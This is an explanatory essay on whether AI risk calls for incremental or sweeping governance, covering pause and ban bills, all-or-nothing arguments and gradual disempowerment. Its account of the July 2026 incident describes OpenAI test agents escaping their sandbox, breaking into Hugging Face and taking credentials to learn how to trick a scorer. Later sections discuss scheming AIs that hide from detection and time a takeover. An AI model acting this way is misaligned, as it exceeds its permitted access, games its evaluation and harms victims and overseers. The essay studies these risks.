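# Small steps or sweeping action: incremental and transformative approaches to governing AI risk

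## What the choice between small steps and sweeping action is about

People who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous disagree about how large the response should be. Some want many limited measures that a government or a company can try, judge and correct. Others want one big change, such as a ban, a treaty or a state-run project. Calls for a pause go back at least to 2023, and the argument reached the United States Congress in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies give independent inspectors the same access as employees, as part of a plan to slow development down. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial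 superintelligence* (2026).

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on very hard cybersecurity problems. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. They escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on a board they had improvised, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI first reported that the agents were after the test's answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could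 trick it. Hugging Face found the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also entered four accounts on other services.

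Both camps can find support in this incident. The victim noticed the break-in and closed the hole, and both companies then tightened their controls, which is roughly how correction by small steps is supposed to work. But OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach for about a week. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. In the essay, he worries about a later swarm, equally misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend) but more capable, which could do catastrophic damage. He thinks such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot", as Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

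People can agree that an incident is a warning and still disagree about how large the response should be. Ten members of the House of Representatives cited escapes by AI agents when they urged their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited the July incident in support of the ban. By 30 November, Amodei had called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and Casar had replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also reports a deeper objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, who argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model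 could become. If they are right, an inspector's approval would be weak evidence that a model is safe, and companies would carry on as before with official approval.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The Sanders–Casar bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it doesn't exceed people at other things. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei writes that it has begun across the industry and, if unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

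An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophical paper about what people who care about the long-term future should work on, points out that a stable worldwide totalitarian regime would count as an existential catastrophe if the world never escaped it. A measure meant to reduce existential risk can therefore create another one if it makes such a regime more likely.

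Under an incremental approach, a government or company takes limited measures one at a time and judges each by its results before choosing the next. For example, Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Business Standard, in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, describes the rule as experimental and reports that Amodei regards it as an initial measure. Anthropic can lengthen the wait or drop it after seeing how useful the two weeks are.

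A transformative approach relies on one large change to the rules, powers or institutions that shape AI. For example, the Sanders–Casar bill would impose the ban and create a cabinet-level department to enforce it. "Transformative" here is unrelated to "transformative AI", a common phrase for AI that remakes society.

In an all-or-nothing framing of AI risk, the outcome is either safety or total loss, and partial success counts for little. The best-known example is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In a passage quoted in the *IABIED Book Review*, they write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

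A totalising response lets one goal override all others and sets no fixed limit on the powers used to reach it. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which new bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would lower the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control over citizens and less cultural and moral diversity, making all later civilisation 5% less valuable. Someone who cared only about existential risk would set up this government, even though doing so lowers expected value. If extinction is worth 0 and the undamaged future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it.

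### How the danger is described, and how large the remedy is

How someone describes the danger from AI and how large a remedy they want are separate questions, although people who talk about extinction often want drastic laws and people who talk about manageable risks often want mild ones. A description may be graded, with harms of many sizes and precautions that each remove part of the risk, or it may be all-or-nothing. A remedy may be limited, changing particular practices inside a system that otherwise goes on as before, or sweeping, halting or reorganising a whole field of activity. Either description can be combined with either remedy, which gives four possible positions, though some views fall between these categories.

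The harm from AI can be all-or-nothing even when its probability is moderate, and it can be graded even when the risk is called "existential". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, Common Dreams reported. That is a moderate probability of a total loss. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, which arrives as one overwhelming event, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover. On the accumulative account, the worst outcome is as bad as anything Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but each smaller harm that a government prevents along the way still reduces the damage.

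| | Limited remedy | Sweeping remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Graded description** | Slower development with tests and inspectors | A halt to new data centres until laws deal with power prices, jobs and other harms |
| **All-or-nothing description** | Better monitoring, to keep misaligned AI below a world-endangering threshold | A permanent ban on superintelligence |

Amodei fits in the top left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, each precaution reduces the risk somewhat, so it makes sense to add them one after another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it. The complaint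 is fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares carry a burden of proof at least as heavy.

The data centre bill that Sanders drafted in March 2026 belongs, with some reservations, at the top right. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passes laws that protect the public. According to Gizmodo, those laws would have to require government approval of AI systems before release, keep data centres from raising electricity prices or worsening climate change, prevent job displacement, and share the economic gains. Most of these requirements address ordinary harms that come in degrees, but the bill's findings also mention warnings of "catastrophic consequences", so the bill draws on both kinds of description.

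The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose position Mowshowitz sets out in *Being Against Handoverism*, is the nearest case for the bottom left. Barak thinks a misaligned AI could endanger the world above a certain threshold. He proposes keeping misaligned systems below it with monitoring and with aligned AI systems (ones that pursue the aims people intend), using gradual improvements on existing methods. Mowshowitz, who would rather nobody built superintelligence, objects that the scheme also needs a cap on the speed of progress and that Barak knows no good way to set one. The objection has some force, because a limited remedy for an all-or-nothing danger may depend on a larger one.

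Several supporters of the Sanders–Casar ban belong at the bottom right. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it on the grounds that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest argument for describing the danger this way, and it is more careful than their book's title. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the book's website, they answer no, because skilled designers could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they expect partial alignment to end in catastrophe, because researchers can run trials only on AIs too weak to do lasting harm, and those differ in many critical ways from the first AI strong enough to make a mistake permanent. Good behaviour 95% of the time in the weak systems may therefore be very little evidence of how the strong one would behave. This is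 still an all-or-nothing framing by the definition given earlier, because it gives partial success little value.

People move from a description of the risk to a remedy through further beliefs, mostly about what would work. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. That is a claim about rivals, and its truth doesn't depend on the shape of the risk. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point in an exchange that *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces. He favours trying many measures at once, but accepts that someone could consistently put the chance of ruin at only 10% and still think that a single remedy would bring it down.

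### When a response becomes totalising

A sweeping remedy can do harm simply by being large, but that is a different fault from being totalising. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, use the term response risk for the chance that measures against a danger turn out to be harmful on balance, and they think the study of existential risk currently carries a high level of it. Four questions help to tell which measures deserve the most suspicion on this score:

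1. Does the measure have a stated scope, so that it is clear which systems, firms or activities it leaves alone?
2. Does it have an end date, or a set point at which someone must review it?
3. Can anyone outside the body that runs it check it or stop it?
4. Is there a cost at which its supporters would give it up?

A response is totalising when all four answers are no. A single no shows where an otherwise bounded measure could gradually become totalising. All four answers are no for the imaginary world government because it governs everyone, it is permanent, no outside body remains to restrain it, and the people who would found it consider no harm except existential risk.

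The data centre moratorium does much better. It would cover only new construction, and Congress could later repeal it. Its end condition is weak, because the halt would last until Congress passes a long list of other laws, which it might never do. The ban on superintelligence is a mixed case. Its sponsors pair it with a pause on other advanced AI that ends once a federal regulator has set safety rules, but the ban itself is permanent. Its scope is written down but fairly wide, since Sanders's office includes systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Courts and later Congresses could still check it, as they can any federal statute. Neither sponsor has named a drawback that would change their mind. The ban is therefore a very large measure with two weak points, one of which, its permanence, has a known remedy. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends reauthorisation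 clauses, under which a major international law or treaty lapses unless governments renew it.

The size of a measure does not affect its score on the test. A small surveillance power with no expiry date or outside overseer would score worse than a nationwide moratorium that had both.

The fourth question is the hardest to apply, since politicians seldom say what would make them abandon a policy. Amodei has said that Anthropic would abandon its strategy of building AI carefully if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Someone who accepts the all-or-nothing framing might reply that the question is unfair, because if the alternative is everyone's death, hardly any sacrifice is too great, and it is reasonable not to name a limit. This is a serious reply, but it assumes that the alternative really is everyone's death and that the remedy cannot itself cause a comparable permanent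 loss. The world government example was designed to challenge the second assumption.

### What remains to be settled

It is unclear whether the framing has an effect of its own. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, describes a scenario of extinction or subjugation that it says "dwarfs the significance of all other problems", and such a picture may lead people to overlook ordinary trade-offs. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds deterministic stories about AI among enthusiasts and social critics as well as among those who fear extinction, and argues that all of them narrow the range of policies people consider. If so, the problem may be the belief that the future is fixed, regardless of which future people expect.

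The choice also depends on how well small steps work, in theory and on their record so far. Westover and Sheffield's objection would be decisive if regulators could learn nothing useful from one model about the next, but much weaker if inspections and incident reports regularly found faults in time to fix them.

The answer also depends on reversibility and time. Correcting course in small steps works only if people can survive and undo their mistakes, and have enough time to learn from one and act on it before the next. A sweeping measure may provide that time, but it may also be an irreversible mistake itself.

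## When AI risk is described as all-or-nothing

The all-or-nothing case, as Yudkowsky and Soares make it, comes down to four premises:

1. At some level of capability, AI becomes able to kill or permanently overpower humanity.
2. Once AI has passed that level, people cannot correct a mistake in its goals.
3. A mistake at that point costs everything, or very nearly everything.
4. An AI with partly good goals does not produce a partly good future.

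If all four claims are true, safety work that is still inadequate when AI reaches the threshold saves nobody. But someone could accept some of the claims and reject others. For example, they could believe that AI will eventually be able to overpower humanity and still expect it to leave most people alive.

### The threshold between weak and dangerous AI

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, Before and After. Before, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone and too weak to resist when people change their goals. After, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. The periods differ in the balance of power between AI and people, which can shift slowly. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that sudden threshold effects in machine intelligence are only their best guess and that their argument does not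 need them. Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover, is not far beyond human level.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, Clara Collier doubts that the argument works without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Collier argues that if AI improves continuously, even quite fast, people will get more than one try, because today's systems will resemble later ones closely enough for researchers to learn from them. Collier also points out that AI has spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, although Yudkowsky once predicted it would spend almost no time there.

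Smooth progress could still produce a sudden change in behaviour, though. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try only when its chance reaches 23%. It behaves well for 22 days and then acts. A very careful company might trick the AI into overrating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18. The company would probably catch the AI and could then study it, but it would have to accept an 18% risk of disaster without knowing the AI's threshold beforehand. Barak, arguing the other side, replies that there would be many copies of such an AI, from several companies, and that people might catch some of them even if every copy judged its chances correctly.

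Yudkowsky and Soares are right that gradual progress does not remove the threshold. Barak also accepts that AI models built deeply into the world's infrastructure could do damage up to and including extinction if they all turned malicious at once. He disagrees with them about how much people will have learned by then.

### Learning from weaker systems

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country after a trial run as mock dictator of a town. Bob's good behaviour in the trial proves little, because the townspeople can still overpower him and he knows it. An AI in a laboratory is in a similar position. Researchers could try to read its internal states, or stage a fake opportunity to seize power, but they would be relying on a theory of how its mind works that nobody had tested on an AI with real power. If the AI built smarter successors, they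 would also need a theory of how minds change in that process. Designers of space probes also can't fully test their work in the conditions it will face. They sometimes succeed at the first attempt, but they have strong predictive theories, which AI researchers lack.

A new environment doesn't always break what worked in the old one. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, as one participant in the LessWrong discussion remarks. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to show that conditions after the threshold will differ in a way that makes what worked before fail. Their best candidate is a change in incentive. An AI that cannot win has a reason to behave well whatever its aims, but it loses that reason once it can win. This is a good reason to distrust laboratory results, but only if the AI already has hidden aims.

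Barak thinks such aims would come to light. He expects a long series of Bobs with gradually increasing responsibility, from an intern to a junior employee, then a manager, and perhaps eventually a mayor. For the all-or-nothing story to come true, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He thinks people are much more likely to see failures of growing size, so a catastrophe would follow many wasted chances to learn.

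The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, serious but well short of catastrophe, fits Barak's forecast fairly well. His critics in the discussion mostly agree that there will be warnings, but they doubt that companies will draw the right lessons from them. One critic expects models to get better at recognising tests and developers to train away whatever misbehaviour they can see. Observed misbehaviour would then fall to zero, which would look like progress.

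Another describes a harder version of the problem. Let X be the level of capability at which a scheming AI (one that secretly pursues its own aims) can reliably avoid detection, and Y the higher level at which it can take over. Researchers can study only schemers below X, yet their methods must work up to Y. Schemers just below X would be the most informative, but researchers would miss many of them. After trying a new training method, they could not be sure whether it had removed the scheming or made the AI better at hiding it. Barak concedes that scheming is among the hardest things to study, but he thinks researchers can learn useful lessons about it from current models, including that the problem is getting worse.

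Steady learning might also fail to keep up, because companies will go on building stronger models after the first dangerous one. One participant in the discussion calls this a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. For illustration, if each of five successive models carried an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe with all five would be about 77%, compared with about 90% if each carried a 2% chance. Past successes would not guarantee that the next model is safe, but reducing the risk from each model would substantially reduce the overall risk.

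### Partial alignment and total loss

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an AI past the threshold would probably ruin everything even if it had some human values. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, they imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the liking for novelty. It might fill the future with one excellent day, repeated forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close could almost surely also keep the AI from acting until they had finished. They use the example to show that alignment is not a single scale on which getting 95% of the way brings 95% of the benefit.

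Humanity might not need much, however. An AI that controlled the universe could support everyone alive with a billionth of its resources. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* includes the observation that people care a little about what weaker creatures want, and will not kill a cow if the reason is trivial enough. An AI with the same slight concern could spare humanity with almost no effect on its other goals.

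Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI's other preferences would distort this concern, and that "free people getting what they want" can be read in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. They think the right kind of caring is a narrow target.

This works as a warning, but listing ways to miss a target doesn't establish how likely a miss is. Collier notes that today's AI learns from human writing, and that when it has acted against people's interests, its motives have not been very alien. Some of the misses would also be much better than extinction. A civilisation stuck with the values of the 2020s would have lost a lot, but billions of people could still lead good lives in it.

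Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of a paper on existential risk by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, disputes the more general view that most possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best achievable. MacAskill and Assadi argue that in the coming century people could influence which values and institutions become permanent, and so make the long-term future much better or worse by means other than preventing an existential catastrophe. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* roughly accepts the all-or-nothing view but still denies that reducing existential risk should be the only priority, arguing that other rules of thumb may work better.

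The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference from imperfect goals to catastrophe. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To endanger humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about another goal that achieving it outweighed that loss. Thorstad grants that power is useful for many goals. Money is too, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. The usual evidence of misaligned goals comes from much simpler systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. When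 asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

The refusal is weak evidence because it shows only that the model could produce the right answer in a conversation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking in was wrong. This does not undermine Thorstad's main point. Those agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and investigators did not report that they aimed to rule the world. Similar agents with far more power might push people aside for the sake of a score, but that claim needs a separate argument.

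### What an uncertain threshold does to the value of effort

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in a takeover, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. For now, people can answer them only with probabilities, which changes what an all-or-nothing outcome implies.

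Suppose the outcome is all-or-nothing, and humanity survives only if its safety effort, on a scale from 0 to 100, reaches some required level. If everyone knows that the level is 80, raising effort from 40 to 60 achieves nothing. But if the level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the same increase lowers the chance of failure from 60% to 40%. Each added point of effort lowers it by one percentage point.

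| Safety effort | Chance of failure if the required level is known to be 80 | Chance of failure if it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 | Chance of failure if it is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 60 | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| 80 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 90 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

In general, raising effort from one level to another reduces the chance of failure by the probability that the required level lies between the two. So when the outcome is all-or-nothing, whether the value of effort is also all-or-nothing depends on how much people know about the required level.

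Much of the dispute between Collier and the book is about this. Commenting on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, Collier agrees that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying and objects only to the claim that current plans are certain to fail. In terms of the example, Collier thinks the required level could lie in many places. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that it is far above anything today's methods can reach, and compare the field today to alchemy.

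If they are right, the argument for partial effort fails. When the required level is somewhere between 70 and 90, as in the last column of the table, moving from 40 to 60 achieves nothing by itself. It could still help as a step towards 90, as when a small inspectorate trains the staff for a large one. If 90 cannot be reached in the time available, the sensible course is not to build the system.

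Partial effort can also backfire by giving false comfort. Suppose again that effort is 40 and the required level could be anywhere from 0 to 100, which gives a 60% chance of failure. A new testing scheme raises effort to 50, which by itself would cut the chance of failure to 50%. But a company, reassured by good test results, builds a more powerful system that needs 20 more points of safety effort, which moves the required level to between 20 and 120. The chance of failure is now 70%, higher than it was before the scheme. Westover and Sheffield have roughly this worry about inspections.

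### Catastrophe by accumulation

The danger described so far is a single kind of event, in which AI becomes able to take control and does so. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh traces this view to writers such as the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh's accumulative alternative borrows from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. In this account, a small disturbance spreads through a network, other parts amplify it, and past a certain point the whole system changes state.

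Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world of 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society could cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. This path therefore also has a threshold, but it comes at the very end, and until then society can partly recover from individual shocks.

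Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a scenario in which no AI has to seek power. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaces most labour, that dependence ends. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

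The outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their say over where the economy goes, or absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the absolute version as a flowchart from capable AI, through its widespread use and the loss of paid work, to people who cannot meet basic needs. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how societies adopt AI and provide for people.

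People would presumably try to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that each means of resistance is under pressure from the others. Voters might want the state to protect human jobs, for example, while companies that profit from replacing workers use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues add that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the gradual loss of human influence. A gradual danger therefore doesn't necessarily call for gradual remedies. If competition undoes each small protection as fast as governments add it, perhaps only a large change to the rules of competition would last.

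Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds these gradual scenarios implausible because they leave out the social mechanisms that would counteract the harm. In both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues, he argues, feedback only makes matters worse, and people move towards disaster without serious opposition. Yet English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers whom AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries also differ in how they regulate technology and protect workers, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. Jedlička expects the path to branch and sometimes reverse, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, the "social singularity" of his title, before the technology arrives.

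The criticism is partly fair. The 2025 paper gives little space to revolt and assumes that AI-equipped security forces would contain one. But Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues would predict. Resistance makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but people could still lose, and violent conflict becomes another possible harm.

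It may not matter much whether any of these slow processes counts as an "existential risk". In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) argue that researchers who ask whether climate change "is" an existential risk treat a matter of likelihood as a yes-or-no question. Three degrees of warming could be manageable in a world with high cooperation and trust, but catastrophic in one full of conflict and autonomous weapons. Beard and Kemp would rather ask how much climate change adds to the overall risk in combination with everything else. The same question is useful for AI. Although extinction either happens or doesn't, mass unemployment or widespread fakes can raise its probability by a little or a lot, and governments can act on that without first deciding how to classify the harm.

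### Whether the description narrows the choice of policy

People who worry about AI disagree about how to talk about it in public. According to *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, "incrementalists" think a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with universities, industry and government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might act on a blunt one. Each group believes what it says and also thinks its approach is the better tactic.

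Critics outside this circle think the all-or-nothing description is harmful. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp object to treating the arrival of human-level or superhuman AI as the one moment that changes every question of government. Optimists expect AI to solve problems such as energy supply after that moment, and pessimists want to prepare for it before anything else. Müller and Spielkamp argue that in either case people stop asking what kinds of AI they want and who should build them. They also suspect that researchers neglect dangers with long causal chains. For example, human rights abuses could erode democracy, and weakened democracies might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They acknowledge that this suspicion needs empirical research.

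Müller and Spielkamp's charge of determinism, the belief that technology advances inevitably, fits company leaders who announce that superhuman AI is on its way. It fits Yudkowsky badly, since he evidently thinks people could stop developing AI. The 2023 article that Müller and Spielkamp cite as a pessimistic example calls for a shutdown.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev look for such assumptions in three texts, each from a different camp. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) represents those who fear extinction, investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) those who want faster development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute's *Research Philosophy* (2022) critics of present harms such as bias and exploitation. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the future each camp hopes for or fears, its view of the present social order, the role it gives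 to science and technology, and how much power it thinks people have to change course.

The texts differ on nearly everything else, but each presents a future that is more or less fixed unless people adopt one radical remedy: a global "off switch" for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and a transfer of power to marginalised communities for the institute. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this "critical juncture logic" and argue that it excludes more experimental policies.

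That finding is about three documents, and Oldenburg and Papyshev leave the question of how such ideas reach policymakers to future research. "Deterministic" is a strong word for texts that urge people to act, since they forecast disaster only if nothing changes. Oldenburg and Papyshev's policy examples include the European Union's risk categories and the computing-power threshold in a 2023 American executive order, and they read both as assuming that officials can identify risks in advance. Neither is a sweeping measure, so even if the assumption shapes policy, it doesn't always push governments towards drastic remedies.

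Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to run pilot schemes, record the harms AI causes, and revise the rules as they learn. They consider the objection that some harms might be visible only when it is too late. They answer that most AI failures today are observable and repeatable, and that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They leave open whether the comparison holds for AI. It holds only if someone can still change the rules after an AI accident, as regulators could after those reactor accidents.

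## The argument from extreme stakes to extreme measures

Describing AI risk as all-or-nothing leaves open how much people should give up to avoid it. One line of reasoning, which comes from philosophers who study existential risk, leads to the answer that they should give up almost anything. It has four steps:

1. If humanity survives, the future could contain vastly more good than the present.
2. The best option is the one with the highest expected value. (To find an option's expected value, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.)
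3. Even a minute cut in the risk of losing the future therefore outweighs any ordinary good.
4. So people should accept any ordinary sacrifice that brings about such a cut.

The best-known figures come from a 2013 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. In a passage that Cremer and Kemp quote in *Democratising Risk*, Bostrom also allows a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will come to exist. He writes that lowering the risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would then do as much good as saving 10²⁰ lives, more than ten billion times today's population, though multiplying out his figures gives an even larger number.

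The calculation can justify any harm that doesn't damage the long-term future itself. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, cutting the risk by a full percentage point is worth 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, a war that killed a billion people would be justified if it achieved that cut and humanity recovered afterwards.

Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like these are inflated, partly because they neglect cumulative risk. Humanity has to survive all later dangers as well as this one. If every later century carried a 10% chance of extinction, for example, humanity could expect about nine more centuries after this one instead of ten million, and about nine billion more lives instead of 10¹⁶. The larger estimates hold only if the risk soon falls almost to zero and stays there, so someone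 who thinks the present is very dangerous needs a reason to expect such a fall.

### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Using expected value causes trouble even if the figures are right. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a person who accepts a long series of trades. Each trade offers ten times as many years of happy life but multiplies the chance of getting them by 0.999, so each one raises the expected value. Ten trades give a 99% chance of ten billion years. After 50,000 trades, the life on offer is unimaginably long, but the chance of receiving it is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person almost certainly dies soon.

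Philosophers call this fanaticism, a technical term for the view that a tiny chance of a good outcome can be better than any certain benefit, provided the outcome is good enough. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, imagines a donor who can either save one life for certain or fund physics research with a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. On expected value theory, the donor should fund the research. Wilkinson defends fanaticism on the grounds that rejecting it has worse implications than accepting it. In the series of trades, for example, anyone who wants to avoid the bad ending must at some point turn down ten times as much happy life because the chance of getting it is 0.1% smaller.

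Yudkowsky named a related problem "Pascal's mugging" long before he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and an unarmed mugger who claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

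A natural defence is to trust bigger promises less. Pascal does this while the mugger is offering money, but he then assigns the same probability to every promise, however large, so the mugger only has to name a big enough prize. Pascal could keep his wallet if he lowered the probability faster than the mugger raised the offer.

That defence works less well against *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), which replaces the magic with figures from research on existential risk. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint of beer, explaining that a secret organisation is preparing a deadly plague and that the brewery, which also makes vaccines, is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the plague is real and a one in a million chance that the beer would then make the difference. With ten quadrillion future lives at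 stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway, which reduces the benefit to a tenth of a life, but that is still a large benefit for the price of a beer.

The stranger points out that every action has some effect on the chance of extinction. Driving to one shop might cause a crash with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that he could invent an equally silly story about the other shop, so the risks cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly, because with so much at stake even the slightest difference would determine which shop he should choose. The stranger finally asks whether Pascal is prepared to kill if the calculation favours it.

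A government that reasoned as in Pascal's wager, letting enormous stakes outweigh tiny probabilities, would be controlled by whoever told it the most frightening story. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers that fail some test of plausibility. Any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary, but governments routinely use arbitrary cut-offs, and Wilkinson's objections to such rules matter more for a complete theory of value than for deciding which threats a ministry should study.

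### When the danger is probable

The usual reply is that, unlike the mugger's promise, AI risk has a substantial probability. Hubinger, for example, estimates it at more than 10%. At that level, the argument doesn't depend on counting future people. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, which would justify a very expensive policy on almost any moral view.

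Cremer and Kemp object that the reply depends on doubtful estimates, and that even if it works for AI, it does not help us decide what to do about dangers that really are improbable. Both points are right, but the second is no reason to neglect a probable danger.

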